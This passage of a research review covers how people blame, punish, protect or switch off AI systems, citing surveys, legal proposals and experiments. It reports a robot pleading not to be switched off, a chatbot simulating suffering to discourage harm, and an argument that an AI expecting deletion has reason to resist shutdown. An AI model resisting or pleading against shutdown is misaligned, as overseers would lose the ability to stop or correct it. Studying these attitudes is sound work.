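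The survey could have missed a real effect of identity threat because it measured the threat poorly. It averaged people's agreement with three statements, including one that robot technology is "challenging the very essence of what it means to be human", but people who agreed with one statement often didn't agree with the others. The measure's reliability was only .50, and researchers usually want at least .70. Pauketat and Anthis also suggest that people may need a reminder before they feel threatened, such as an article about AI becoming more creative than humans.

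Heering and Leone predicted that SDO would have more influence on harsh punishment among people who had been made to feel powerless, because powerlessness makes people more sensitive to threats to the existing order. If the same applies to AI, a doctor who likes hierarchy would become harsher towards the triage system after learning that it outperforms doctors. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants that information before they read about the woman's death.

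## Does seeing a mind in a machine make people blame it more?

People blame an AI system somewhat more for a moral wrong when its description makes it sound humanlike. But they can judge a machine harshly without seeing a mind in it, and when the harm is an accident, they may judge it more harshly if it seems to have less of a mind. Almost all of this evidence is about blame, responsibility or how wrong an act was, and very little is about punishment.

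### From agency to blame

Suppose the brother of the woman who died believes that the triage system can plan and weigh alternatives. It then seems to him that the system chose to leave her in the waiting room. If he thinks it could have chosen better, he blames it, and punishing it seems fair. But a person can take one of these steps without taking the next. Someone can think that a satnav plans routes without thinking that it chose to make them late, and can blame a child for breaking a window without wanting the child punished.

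In a model by Malle and colleagues, people also blame someone who caused harm by accident if that person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to AI. Its explanation of blame for accidents fits the triage case better, since nobody thinks the system meant to kill anyone. Agency still matters, because only something with some control over its actions could have prevented the death.

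Ungless and colleagues argue that the public's desire for punishment depends on the capacities an AI seems to have, regardless of those it actually has. They cite a study by Stuart and Kneer in which participants agreed that a robot knew its action would do harm, and meant "knew" literally.

Some evidence connects perceived agency directly with punishment. *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) describes an earlier survey in which people compared pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. When people were asked which character would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death, their answers followed perceived agency more closely than perceived experience. Experience mattered more when they were asked which character it would be more painful to harm.

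### Doers and sufferers

Gray and Wegner went on to propose that people cast others as either doers or sufferers of harm, which they call moral typecasting. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

- A typical wrong involves somebody who does it and somebody who suffers it, such as a thief and the owner of the stolen goods.
- Nobody has both roles in the same act.
- People carry these roles over to other situations, so they find it hard to see a villain as a victim.
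- The more someone seems to be a doer, the less that person therefore seems able to suffer.

If this is right, seeing the triage system as a wrongdoer should make people think it is less capable of being hurt, which would give them one less reason to object to deleting it. The theory is meant to cover good deeds too, so a heroic robot should also seem less sensitive to pain.

In one of Gray and Wegner's studies, 69 people read that Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cut Roger's leg. Participants held Sam less responsible when he was 5 than when he was 25, and they thought Roger felt more pain when Roger was the child. Typecasting predicts both results, but people may simply have separate beliefs about how responsible children are and how much pain they feel. Other studies in the paper varied how much good or evil a person had done.

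Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) later extended the idea to all moral judgement, which they think rests on a mental template of an intentional agent and a suffering patient. *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) argues that this template is too narrow to cover all of morality and raises concerns about the data. Xiao, who planned a replication, described the original studies as influential but too small to be reliable, and noted that nobody had yet repeated them.

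### Blame for an AI with a dog

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether seeing a mind in an AI leads people to blame it, and whether they then blame the humans involved less. In the first study, 180 people each read three cases based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's mental capacities and divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned about 8% to the AI and about 40% to the programmer.

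People who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned it a larger share of the responsibility. Its perceived capacity to feel (experience) mattered more than its perceived ability to plan (agency). Each additional point of experience on a seven-point scale was associated with 4.1 percentage points more responsibility, compared with only 1.0 for agency. If blame depended mainly on agency, agency should have had the stronger association. Joo points out that people already attribute some agency to AI but hardly any feelings, and that a being without feelings may not seem able to understand how its actions affect others.

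The ratings of agency and experience also rose together (r = .50), but on the simplest reading of moral typecasting, one should fall as the other rises. This doesn't refute the theory, because Gray and Wegner accept that people may also differ in how much mind they see overall.

Joo then ran two experiments. In Study 2, participants (163 people) read about an AI that put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines, or one that censored important news. The humanlike version gave the AI personal details. The vaccine system, for example, was "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking, had a dog and loved Star Wars. Study 3 had 101 participants and concerned an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The humanlike version was "Tony", who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions.

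| Who was at fault? | Study 2, humanlike AI (1 to 7) | Study 2, plain AI (1 to 7) | Study 3, humanlike AI (share) | Study 3, plain AI (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 3.03 | 2.36 | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Programmer | 6.13 | 5.78 | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Company | 6.04 | 5.63 | 23.2% | 29.5% |
| Government | 5.23 | 5.02 | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| Company's AI management team | – | – | 30.1% | 31.0% |

The humanlike AI got more blame in both experiments, but far less than its programmer or the company. In Study 2, participants rated each party separately and didn't blame any of the humans less when the AI was humanlike. In Study 3, the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's, and most of it seems to have come from the company's.

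The evidence is thin for Joo's warning that companies could use a humanlike AI as a scapegoat. Study 3 used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, and the results for the AI and the company were barely significant (p = .04 and .045). Neither would have been significant in the usual two-tailed test. A one-tailed test is also hard to justify for the company, because Joo had not predicted which of the humans would benefit.

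In Study 2, the personal details did not change how much people liked, trusted or feared the AI. Joo takes this as a sign that people can blame an AI more without feeling more negative about it. All three of Joo's studies predate ChatGPT, as does the experiment by Lima and colleagues.

### When the cause is unclear

In Joo's cases there was no doubt about what the AI had done. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, studied what happens when it is unclear whether a person or a machine caused a failure. In Japan, 48 people played a money game against a woman, a small robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, both players either asked for more money or left it to the other:

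- If only one player asked for more, that player got 100 yen and the other got 20.
- If both asked, each lost 10 yen.
- If neither asked, they got nothing.

The researchers falsely told participants that earlier players had earned 500 yen on average. The partner asked for more in six of the ten rounds, in random order. A participant who asked every time would therefore have earned only 340 yen. Afterwards, participants rated how responsible they and their partner each were for the disappointing result.

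Participants who thought the robot more capable of feeling held it more responsible relative to themselves (r = .34), but those who saw more agency in it held it less responsible (r = -.43). Kawai and colleagues suggest that participants doubted that such an intelligent partner had caused the failure, and so blamed themselves. The triage system could likewise receive less blame if the hospital didn't know whether the software or a nurse had made the mistake.

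The computer's correlations, .28 and -.23, were not significant, but they were not much weaker than the robot's. A sample of 48 is too small to show that people treat robots and computers differently. The stakes were also tiny, and the researchers note that Japanese people tend to blame themselves for failure.

### Do harmful robots seem to have more of a mind?

Causing harm might also change how much of a mind people see in a machine. Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, tested two opposite predictions. Moral typecasting implies that a robot should seem more like an agent after it deliberately hurts someone, while research on dehumanization (the denial of human qualities to others) suggests that it should seem less like one.

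In the first experiment, 125 people read about a care robot and an old man who trips. They saw less agency and consciousness in a robot that attacked him than in one that failed to catch him. In the second, 112 people looked at pictures. A robot with a club seemed to them less capable of feeling than one reaching out to help, but the difference in agency was not significant. In the third, 129 people watched animations in which either a robot or a human kicked the man in the back or ran to help him. They saw less agency, experience and consciousness in the attacker than in the helper, whether it was a robot or a human.

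These results count against typecasting, but "dehumanization" may be too strong a word. The agency questionnaire asked whether the robot understood other people and knew right from wrong, and a robot that kicks an old man gives good reason to answer no. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016) similarly found that people denied agency to wrongdoers mainly because of what they inferred from the behaviour, and less because they wanted to see them punished.

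In the animations, participants rated the attack as clearly intentional (6.30 out of 7) even though they saw less of a mind in the attacker. So an act can look deliberate without making the attacker seem especially capable. Swiderska and Küster asked participants how wrong the act was, but not how much the robot was to blame or whether it deserved punishment.

### Judging machines by their outcomes

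Perhaps people can be harsh towards a machine without seeing a mind in it. In Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues' *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Americans reacted to the same act by either a human or a machine, such as accidentally digging up a grave with an excavator. The book concludes that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." Hidalgo adds in a Scientific American article, *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, that people were less forgiving of machines in accidents, especially when somebody got hurt.

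He explained the difference in *Man Judging Machine*, an interview with City Journal. He said people either think a human acted intentionally or excuse that person completely, while they see less intention in machines but don't fully excuse them for accidents. If a nurse makes a fatal error, she can say she was trying to help, and people will take that into account. People who don't think a triage system can try to help can judge its fatal error only by the outcome.

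The two explanations therefore differ most in their predictions about accidents. If blame depends on seeing agency, people should be most lenient towards a machine that seems mindless, but if people judge machines by outcomes, they should be harshest towards that machine when it does serious damage by accident.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, ran an experiment that can help decide between them. They analysed the answers of 625 people in the United Kingdom who read about "Alice". Alice was either a human or a machine, and the machine was described as having high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's actions were in nine stories, including a failed evacuation, biased university admissions and a car accident.

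The researchers used these ratings to estimate how wrongness (W) depends on harm (H) and intention (I), all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I
- High-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI
- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

HI is harm multiplied by intention, so in the last two equations harm counts for more when it seems deliberate. For the low-agency machine, harm counts equally whether or not it was intended. The table shows the equations' results for three kinds of case.

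| Predicted wrongness (0 to 1) | Low-agency machine | High-agency machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe accident (H = 1, I = 0) | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Median harm and intention (H = 0.4, I = 0.2) | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Severe and fully intended harm (H = 1, I = 1) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

After a severe accident, people judge the low-agency machine most harshly, as the outcome explanation predicts. More agency makes the judgement harsher only when perceived intention is above 0.53, and participants usually saw much less than that.

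The result in the bottom row is less certain. Zhang and colleagues left out a term for agency and intention because it was not significant in one of their two analyses. Including it shrinks the gap between the two machines for severe, intended harm from about 0.15 to 0.03. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people judge accidents less harshly when a machine is described as having agency, but weak evidence that they judge deliberate harm more harshly. Describing the machine as able to feel had no reliable effect.

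This is compatible with Joo's results because the questions were different. A person can think that a humanlike AI's mistake was less terrible and also more the AI's own. Joo's cases, such as discrimination and censorship, also look more like choices than a swerving car does. The data give some support to the idea that seeing a mind increases blame when the harm looks like a choice, but they favour the outcome explanation for accidents like the triage error.

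### Chatbots and AI agents

Recent studies of real AI products also suggest that how much agency people see in a system is only loosely related to how responsible they hold it. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated AI systems, animals, objects and people. Cicero, an AI that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AIs on agency but fairly low on moral agency. The researchers measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the system to harm a person and how responsible it would be for a bad outcome. A self-driving Tesla scored highest of the AIs on that measure, and people rated it about as responsible as a chimpanzee.

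AIs that people saw as having more of a mind did tend to be seen as having more moral agency. The car may have scored high because a car, unlike a board-game program, can kill someone, which would again suggest that outcomes matter.

Chatbot users draw a similar distinction. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, participants on average rated chatbots as moderate in agency (3.77) but lower in control over and responsibility for their own actions (2.53). The scores come from different questionnaires, so the size of the gap means little.

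Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing the connection between mind and blame with current AI. They gave 199 American mock jurors two cases each in which generative AI had contributed to an unintended harm. In one case, criminals cloned a person's voice for a fake kidnapping. In another, an AI system deleted a company's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

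About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. This was only weakly correlated with how they rated the AI systems they used in daily life (.12 for agency and .11 for experience), and either correlation could be due to chance. But the jurors didn't rate the systems in the cases, and two-thirds of them gave the lowest possible rating on both questions about feelings. They had also just learned legal tests for fault, which may have made them rely less on their intuitions.

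The jurors' explanations suggest that they cared more about how independently the AI had acted. One put 65% of the fault on the AI because it deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35%, reasoning that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In 27% to 73% of these judgements, depending on how one counts, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim rather than all of it going to the company. One juror, who had given 15% to the AI, raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and lowered the company's from 40% to 30%. In a real lawsuit, a change like that could reduce the victim's compensation.

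### From blame to punishment

Few studies test whether seeing agency in a machine makes people more willing to punish it. Ladak and colleagues cite one in which people saw more capacity for thought and language in more humanlike robots, and were more willing to punish them as a result. Together with the survey about babies, dogs and God, this suggests that perceived agency matters for punishment too.

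But punishment doesn't always follow blame. Some participants in Lima and colleagues' experiment wanted to punish a machine they thought was unaware of its offence. In Lee and colleagues' work, perceived mind predicted punishment more reliably than blame. None of the studies in this section measured support for shutdown, retraining or deletion.

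## Does moral status protect a machine from harsh measures?

Most Americans say it is right to protect an AI from vengeful punishment if it can suffer, but only about one in six believes that such an AI exists yet. Moral status wouldn't make every harsh measure against a machine wrong. A reversible shutdown takes much less from such a machine than deletion does, and people could accept shutdown while rejecting deletion.

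### Revenge against a machine that can suffer

The best evidence on public opinion comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run several times since 2021 by Sentience Institute, an American research group. The first wave questioned 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports that 75.8% agreed with the statement "It is right to protect sentient robots/AIs from vindictive or retaliatory punishment."

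That percentage leaves out people who answered "no opinion", who made up about 17% of the sample on average across this statement and two similar ones. If the share for this statement was close to that average, about 63% of the whole sample agreed with it at least "somewhat".

The statement is also about a sentient machine, and the questionnaire defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". In the 2024 wave, 17% of respondents thought sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45% thought they didn't and 38% weren't sure. The 75.8% figure therefore reflects what people think they would owe a kind of machine that few of them believe exists. Someone who agreed with the statement could consistently want the hospital's triage system deleted if she thinks the program feels nothing.

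The words "vindictive or retaliatory" narrow the statement further, because few people would describe a punishment they support as vindictive. The brother of the woman who died might think the triage system deserves deletion and still agree that nobody should take petty revenge on machines. So the result doesn't conflict with the experiment by Lima and colleagues, in which most participants wanted some punishment for a machine that had broken the law. Those participants mostly thought the machine was unaware, and they were not told that the punishment would be vindictive.

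Pauketat and colleagues based the statement on work by the Center for Reducing Suffering, which distinguishes three reasons for deliberately making others suffer: sadism, retribution and the wish to carry out a threat. The questionnaire has a statement about each. Of the respondents, 81.6% supported protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain, about six points more than supported protection from retaliation, so a few apparently found revenge easier to defend than cruelty for pleasure.

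The researchers acknowledge that some people may have agreed mainly because it sounded decent. But the same respondents also gave less kind answers, with 80.1% in the 2021 wave agreeing that robots and AIs should be subservient to humans. People can evidently want machines to obey and still oppose revenge on the ones that can suffer.

### Support for never building such machines

In the same wave, 57.7% of people with an opinion supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, which is about half of the whole sample. Such a ban would leave no sentient AI to punish or protect. It isn't a harsh measure, because it doesn't respond to anything a particular system did or might do.

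People could support the ban out of fear of such machines or concern for them. The researchers drew partly on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called for a moratorium on conscious machines because they might suffer. The survey did not ask respondents for their reasons, but support for this ban and two others, on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, did not correlate with how much moral consideration people gave to sentient AI, so supporters were no more or less protective of sentient machines than other people.

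Support for the ban has since grown, according to the newest published results (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026).

| Survey wave | Adults surveyed | Support for a global ban on developing AI sentience |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
| April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 62% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |

The increase between the first two waves could be due to chance. The total increase of eight points is probably real, because by a rough calculation it is more than three times its standard error. The institute also ran a wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*) but does not seem to have published the results.

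Attitudes to retaliatory punishment show no comparable sign of change. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared 93 answers and composite scores between 2021 and 2023, and only nine had changed significantly. People felt more threatened by AI and saw more of a mind in it, but the researchers do not mention retaliation among the notable changes.

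They suggest that fear of AI may compete with moral concern for it. If so, alarming news could make people less willing to protect sentient machines. The evidence for this is thin. As the sense of threat rose, support for policies to protect sentient AI fell slightly but not significantly, and moral concern for animal-like robots increased. The 2024 wave also came long before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't show how people's sympathies respond to a serious incident.

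The 2024 wave suggests that online experiments may misrepresent public opinion about AI. The researchers gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that many psychologists use to recruit participants. Support for the ban was 57% on Prolific, nine points lower than in the national sample. Prolific users also showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. Differences in age, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap in moral concern. It is unclear how these differences would distort a study of harsh measures, because people who care less about AI should object less to deletion, but people who fear AI less should also have less reason to support deletion.

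### Damage, reprogramming and legal rights

The AIMS questionnaire has no statement about switching off or deleting a sentient AI. The closest two statements are about damaging and reprogramming one without its consent. In 2021, 67.8% of respondents agreed that physical damage would be wrong. Pauketat and colleagues found less support for the view that reprogramming would be wrong than for some other protections, such as safeguards in research. The reprogramming result matters more for a system like the triage program, which has no body to damage but which engineers can easily retrain.

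Support for giving sentient AI legal rights was lower still, at 37.2%, about half the share who wanted to protect it from retaliation. Many people would apparently condemn an owner for tormenting a sentient machine but wouldn't give the machine the right to sue.

A survey of 1,061 American adults explored this reluctance in more detail. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, asked about general legal protection, legal personhood and standing, which is the right to bring a lawsuit. Participants answered for sentient AI and for eight other groups:

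- humans inside and outside the country's jurisdiction,
- humans living in the near and the far future,
- non-human animals,
- the environment, and
- corporations and unions.

About a third of participants would grant sentient AI personhood and standing in at least some cases, fewer than for any other group. They also wanted less legal protection for sentient AI than for every group except corporations. Liberals favoured protection and personhood more than conservatives did.

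Participants wanted more protection for animals than for sentient AI, although both can feel pleasure and pain. Perhaps they thought that being alive or having a natural origin matters too. They might also have struggled to believe in a sentient machine, even when asked to assume one. Convincing evidence of sentience would make people more protective if they simply don't believe machines can feel, but it would have much less effect if they think feelings aren't enough.

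Lawyers seem no more eager to treat AI as a person. Martínez and Winter cite a survey of law professors at leading American universities, in which just over 6% considered some AI beings persons under the law. In another survey, of 500 law professors across the English-speaking world, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for giving sentient AI standing. The second figure is much higher partly because the question was about sentient AI, and partly because it was only about whether there was a reasonable legal basis.

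### Which features make harming an AI seem wrong?

People give some machines more moral weight than others. In the 2021 AIMS survey, respondents rated how much moral concern they should show for various AIs. Exact digital copies of human brains scored 3.33 on average, and video game characters scored 2.46. But the two differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show which difference matters.

A conjoint experiment can separate the effects of an AI's different features. It works like a vignette experiment, except that researchers vary several features at once, setting each one independently at random. Participants then judge how wrong it would be to harm each imaginary AI.

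Suppose an experiment had just two features and produced these invented results:

| Share who call it wrong to harm the AI | Doesn't express emotions | Expresses emotions |
|---|---|---|
| No body | 30% | 42% |
| Humanlike body | 40% | 56% |

Expressing emotions adds 12 points for an AI without a body and 16 for one with a body, or 14 on average. A body adds 10 points for an AI that doesn't express emotions and 14 for one that does, or 12 on average. Averaging in this way is efficient because every answer helps to estimate every feature's effect. With 11 features and only two versions of each, there are 2,048 possible AIs, too many to compare one by one.

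*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,163 participants that tested how 11 features of an AI affect how wrong it seems to harm it. Emotion expression and moral judgement were among the features that most increased how wrong it seemed, and a humanlike body also had a large effect.

The triage system has no body and shows no emotion, so few people would feel that deleting it wrongs it. A chatbot that apologizes to the dead woman's brother might get more sympathy, even if it had no more inner life than the triage system. The effect of moral judgement is the least helpful to an AI that has caused harm. If people protect machines partly because the machines seem to know right from wrong, an AI that has just let somebody die may lose that protection when people are deciding what to do with it.

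This last step is a guess. Participants judged how wrong it would be to harm an AI, not what to do with one that had hurt somebody. They might also have taken "harm" to mean insults or physical damage and not considered deletion. An average effect can also hide large differences. In the invented example, emotions matter a third more when the AI has a body, which the 14-point figure doesn't show.

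### A harmful creation becomes its inventor's property

In most of these studies, participants get a description of the machine and then say how people should treat it. Experiments on created agents, published in 2026, instead tested whether what a creation does affects how people see its status. Participants more often judged a creation to be its inventor's property when it did harm than when it did good.

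If the same holds for real AI systems, people would be least receptive to an appeal to moral status right after an incident. People might have talked about the triage system as a colleague who deserved some credit if it had spotted a rare illness and saved the woman. After her death, they might call it the hospital's machine, and an owner can normally scrap a machine without asking anyone. The animations of a robot kicking an old man suggest the same pattern, since that robot seemed less capable of feeling than a helpful one.

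Another, less hostile explanation is that participants called a harmful creation somebody's property because they were looking for a human to hold responsible, just as people are more eager to find a dog's owner after the dog has bitten someone. If so, they had not lowered their opinion of the creation itself.

The experiments also found that judgements about ownership did not align closely with judgements about rights, so we can't conclude that people think a creation loses its rights when it does harm. The law separates ownership from rights too, since a dog's owner may not torture it. A person could say that the hospital owns the triage system but may not delete it without a good reason.

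To find out whether people are less willing to protect an AI that has caused harm, researchers would have to ask directly about deletion. They could describe a sentient AI, randomly vary whether it saved or killed a patient, and ask separately who owns it, what rights it has and whether its owner may delete it. They should also include a version in which the AI causes no harm but is expensive to run. If people allow deletion equally often in every version, they are basing that judgment on ownership rather than on the harm the AI caused.

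### Why opposing revenge doesn't mean opposing shutdown

People who want to protect a sentient machine from revenge may still want somebody to be able to stop it. Similarly, most people think it is wrong to beat a prisoner, but few conclude that prisoners should be free to leave.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% wanted an off switch for powerful AI. In the AIMS sample, 63% of respondents, including those who answered "no opinion", wanted to protect sentient AI from retaliation. If both figures held in one population, at least 49% would hold both views, because the figures add up to 149%. The real overlap is uncertain because the surveys were nearly five years apart and the off-switch question did not mention sentience. But the two views can't belong to separate groups of people unless one of them has become much rarer.

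Shutting down an AI that has moral status is easier to defend if the shutdown is reversible. Suppose that the triage system could feel, and that the hospital stopped it and kept all its files. It would feel nothing while it was off, and the hospital could later restart it where it had stopped. If the files stay secure, this protects against further harm as well as deletion does, but a person who wants retribution would probably find it too mild. Asking people about a sentient AI could therefore help to reveal their motives. If participants were told that suspension was equally safe and still chose deletion, precaution alone wouldn't explain the choice.

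### AI rights with an off switch

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, October 2026) proposes that, if AI persons ever exist, American law should treat suspending one differently from destroying one. The paper responds to Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, who worry that giving AI rights would make it harder to switch off dangerous systems. Alexander and Simon don't want these rights for today's systems, and their proposal isn't evidence of public opinion.

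The two authors assume that an AI person would have a fundamental right to continuity of existence, much as humans have a right to life. Deletion would violate this right, but a suspension that preserves the system's weights and current state would not, because the same individual could resume later. Suspension would restrict only the AI's liberty, and governments already restrict human liberty to protect the public, for example through quarantine or by confining dangerous psychiatric patients. They compare suspension to dreamless sleep, except that humans still age while they sleep.

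They then apply the principle of proportionality, which requires a government to use the least restrictive means that will achieve a legitimate aim. If a suspension is enough to protect people, the government may suspend the system but may not delete it. How much procedure the AI is entitled to depends on three things that American courts weigh under the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*:

- how much the person stands to lose,
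- how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would help, and
- how strong the government's own interest is.

A suspended AI loses relatively little, and officials can correct a mistake by restarting it, so a quick decision with a review afterwards may be enough. Because deletion is permanent, the same three considerations call for much stronger safeguards.

| Measure | Human parallel in the proposal | Main safeguard |
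|---|---|---|
| Reversible shutdown | Quarantine or psychiatric confinement | Prompt review, then further reviews at set intervals |
| Forced retraining | Compulsory psychiatric treatment | The highest level of scrutiny by courts |
| Deletion | The death penalty | Conviction for a sufficiently grave crime |

For a being with moral status, retraining might be worse than a shutdown because it changes the being's character or values, even though it may sound like the mildest of the three measures. Alexander and Simon mention the worry that retraining could amount to brainwashing, and they would prefer something closer to education where possible. The AIMS respondents had weaker objections to reprogramming, so they may not share this worry.

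### From suspension to trial

The proposal treats dangerous systems differently depending on whether they have already done serious harm. If a system only shows signs of danger, a specialized AI without personhood would suspend it at once. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart it. The suspended system can't speak for itself, so an agent it had chosen in advance would represent it. If the board kept the system off, the government would have to justify the suspension again at every review and might also have to pay for research into making the system safe.

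After serious harm, the authorities would suspend the AI and then put it on trial, with a higher standard of proof. The court could order permanent alteration or deletion only if it found the AI guilty, and the authorities would restart the AI if it was acquitted.

If the triage system somehow qualified as a person, the hospital could still stop it on the night the woman died, and few people would object. But if the system, like everyone else, could not reasonably have foreseen the error, a court would probably not find it guilty even of negligence. Once engineers had repaired the fault, there would be no safety reason to keep it off either. The hospital would then put it back into use, and the brother would get neither the deletion he wanted nor a verdict that anyone had wronged his sister. In a case like this, the proposal would widen the retribution gap, because it rules out punishing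 the machine as a scapegoat.

### Can a dangerous AI keep its rights?

Under the proposal, a machine that was trustworthy when the state recognized it as a person would keep its fundamental rights even if it later became dangerous. The proposal's reasoning is that the state recognizes natural persons and doesn't create them, so it can't revoke their fundamental rights, just as a murderer doesn't stop being a person. This would guard against the shift in the created-agents experiments, where a harmful creation looked more like property, because the AI would have its status before the incident, whatever people felt afterwards.

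The criteria for personhood include moral alignment, meaning a firm tendency to act on appropriate moral principles, along with reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity, the ability to keep promises and possibly sentience. A system that nobody could align would probably not qualify, so it would have no right against being deleted. After a disaster, a prosecutor could therefore argue that the AI had never been aligned and that the state had recognized it as a person by mistake. If courts accepted that argument, personhood would not protect AI systems in exactly the cases where it was meant to. Requiring moral alignment also excludes a machine that can suffer but can't behave morally. The two authors note that animals have legal protection without being persons, and such a machine would need something similar.

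It may also be unclear which individual the court is protecting. Alexander and Simon point out that a language model can run as billions of short-lived copies on different servers, and that a lasting identity would be easier to establish for a robot with its own memory and no backup. If twenty hospitals ran the same triage program, shutting down one copy might be no more than closing a window on a computer, and deleting all twenty could count as one killing, twenty killings or none.

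If nobody ever restarts a suspended system, it loses everything it would have lost by deletion, as both authors concede. They propose regular review, but a review board may find it safer to keep a feared machine off than to take responsibility for restarting it. They also claim only that suspension would be adequate for "almost every" scenario relevant to safety. One exception might be a system whose files are too dangerous to keep.

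One hopeful argument for giving AI systems rights is that it might make shutdown easier. An AI that expects deletion has a reason to resist, but if it trusts a promise that somebody will review its case and may restart it, it has less to lose by cooperating. This game-theoretic argument assumes that the AI cares about its future and believes the promise. Governments would therefore have to keep their promises even to AIs that had frightened or hurt people, when public demand for deletion would probably be strongest.

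## What do people do when they must harm or switch off a machine themselves?

Many people turn down a small reward rather than hurt a chatbot, even though most of them doubt that it can suffer. But people have also smashed a robot with a hammer when an experimenter told them to, and some have given up money to punish a computer that cheated them. In these experiments people had to act, whereas almost all the evidence so far comes from answers to questions. They could inflict simulated pain, press an off button, cut a robot's power or reduce a computer's winnings, but they couldn't retrain or delete an AI system. In most cases the machine had done nothing wrong, so the results are better evidence about people's reluctance to harm machines than about their wish to punish them.

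### The AI Harm Game

The preprint *Moral Concern for AI* introduces the AI Harm Game, which 498 Americans played for three rounds with GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. In each round they could harm the AI for a small cash bonus, or refrain and forgo it. GPT-4o vividly simulated suffering when they harmed it and expressed gratitude when they refrained.

Participants harmed the AI in an average of 1.4 of the three rounds, so they turned down the bonus slightly more than half the time. This average could mean that nearly everyone harmed it once or twice, or that almost half harmed it every time and the rest never did. In any case, more than half must have spared it at least once, because if half had harmed it in all three rounds, they alone would have brought the average to 1.5. By similar reasoning, at least 45% must have harmed it at least once.

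Women and older people were more reluctant to harm the AI. People who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy (a trait that includes callousness and a lack of remorse) were more willing. The link with psychopathy suggests that people refrained partly because they reacted to the AI's apparent distress as they would to a person's. The link with selfishness is harder to interpret, since selfish people may simply have wanted the bonus more.

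Participants also became less willing to harm the AI in later rounds. Reading about its pain may have put them off. But some people probably harmed it in the first round out of curiosity, and they had no reason to do it again once they knew what would happen.

People who doubt that AIs can suffer can still have reasons to pay to spare one. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that the AI feels pain can sensibly give up a few cents to avoid the risk. Others may have been certain that it felt nothing but still found the text unpleasant to read, much as people look away from a violent scene in a film. And some may not have wanted to be the kind of person who hurts something that begs, or to look like one to the researchers. The preprint concludes that people's moral impulses "may generalize" to their future relationships with AI. All these explanations fit that conclusion, but only the first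 involves believing that the AI might suffer.

An earlier version of the experiment, *Reluctance to Harm AI*, had 394 participants from Prolific, who played with ChatGPT-4. The AI claimed that it could suffer and pleaded for the harm to stop. Most participants didn't believe it, but they harmed it in only 1.8 of the three rounds on average. Both versions therefore produced the main finding, although only the earlier group took the bonus more often than not. The model and the participants both changed between versions, so the difference doesn't show that people are becoming kinder to AI.

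The game's main limitation for this report is that the AI had done nothing to the participants. They could earn a bonus by harming an innocent machine, whereas people who punish usually gain nothing and believe their target is guilty. Someone who passed up the bonus might still have wanted GPT-4o shut down if it had just caused a patient's death.

### A robot that asks to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, studied shutdown directly. They had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a Nao, the small humanoid robot that Lee and colleagues used in their story about the miners. Each participant planned a week's activities with the robot and then answered its questions about things like pizza and pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants, claiming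 that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and kept to the task with the others. An experimenter secretly controlled it from another room.

A voice from a loudspeaker then said that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. About half of them heard the robot protest, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and say that it was scared. Of these 43 people, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 for whom the robot said nothing. The difference is 28 percentage points, but with so few participants the true figure could be from about 13 to 42 points.

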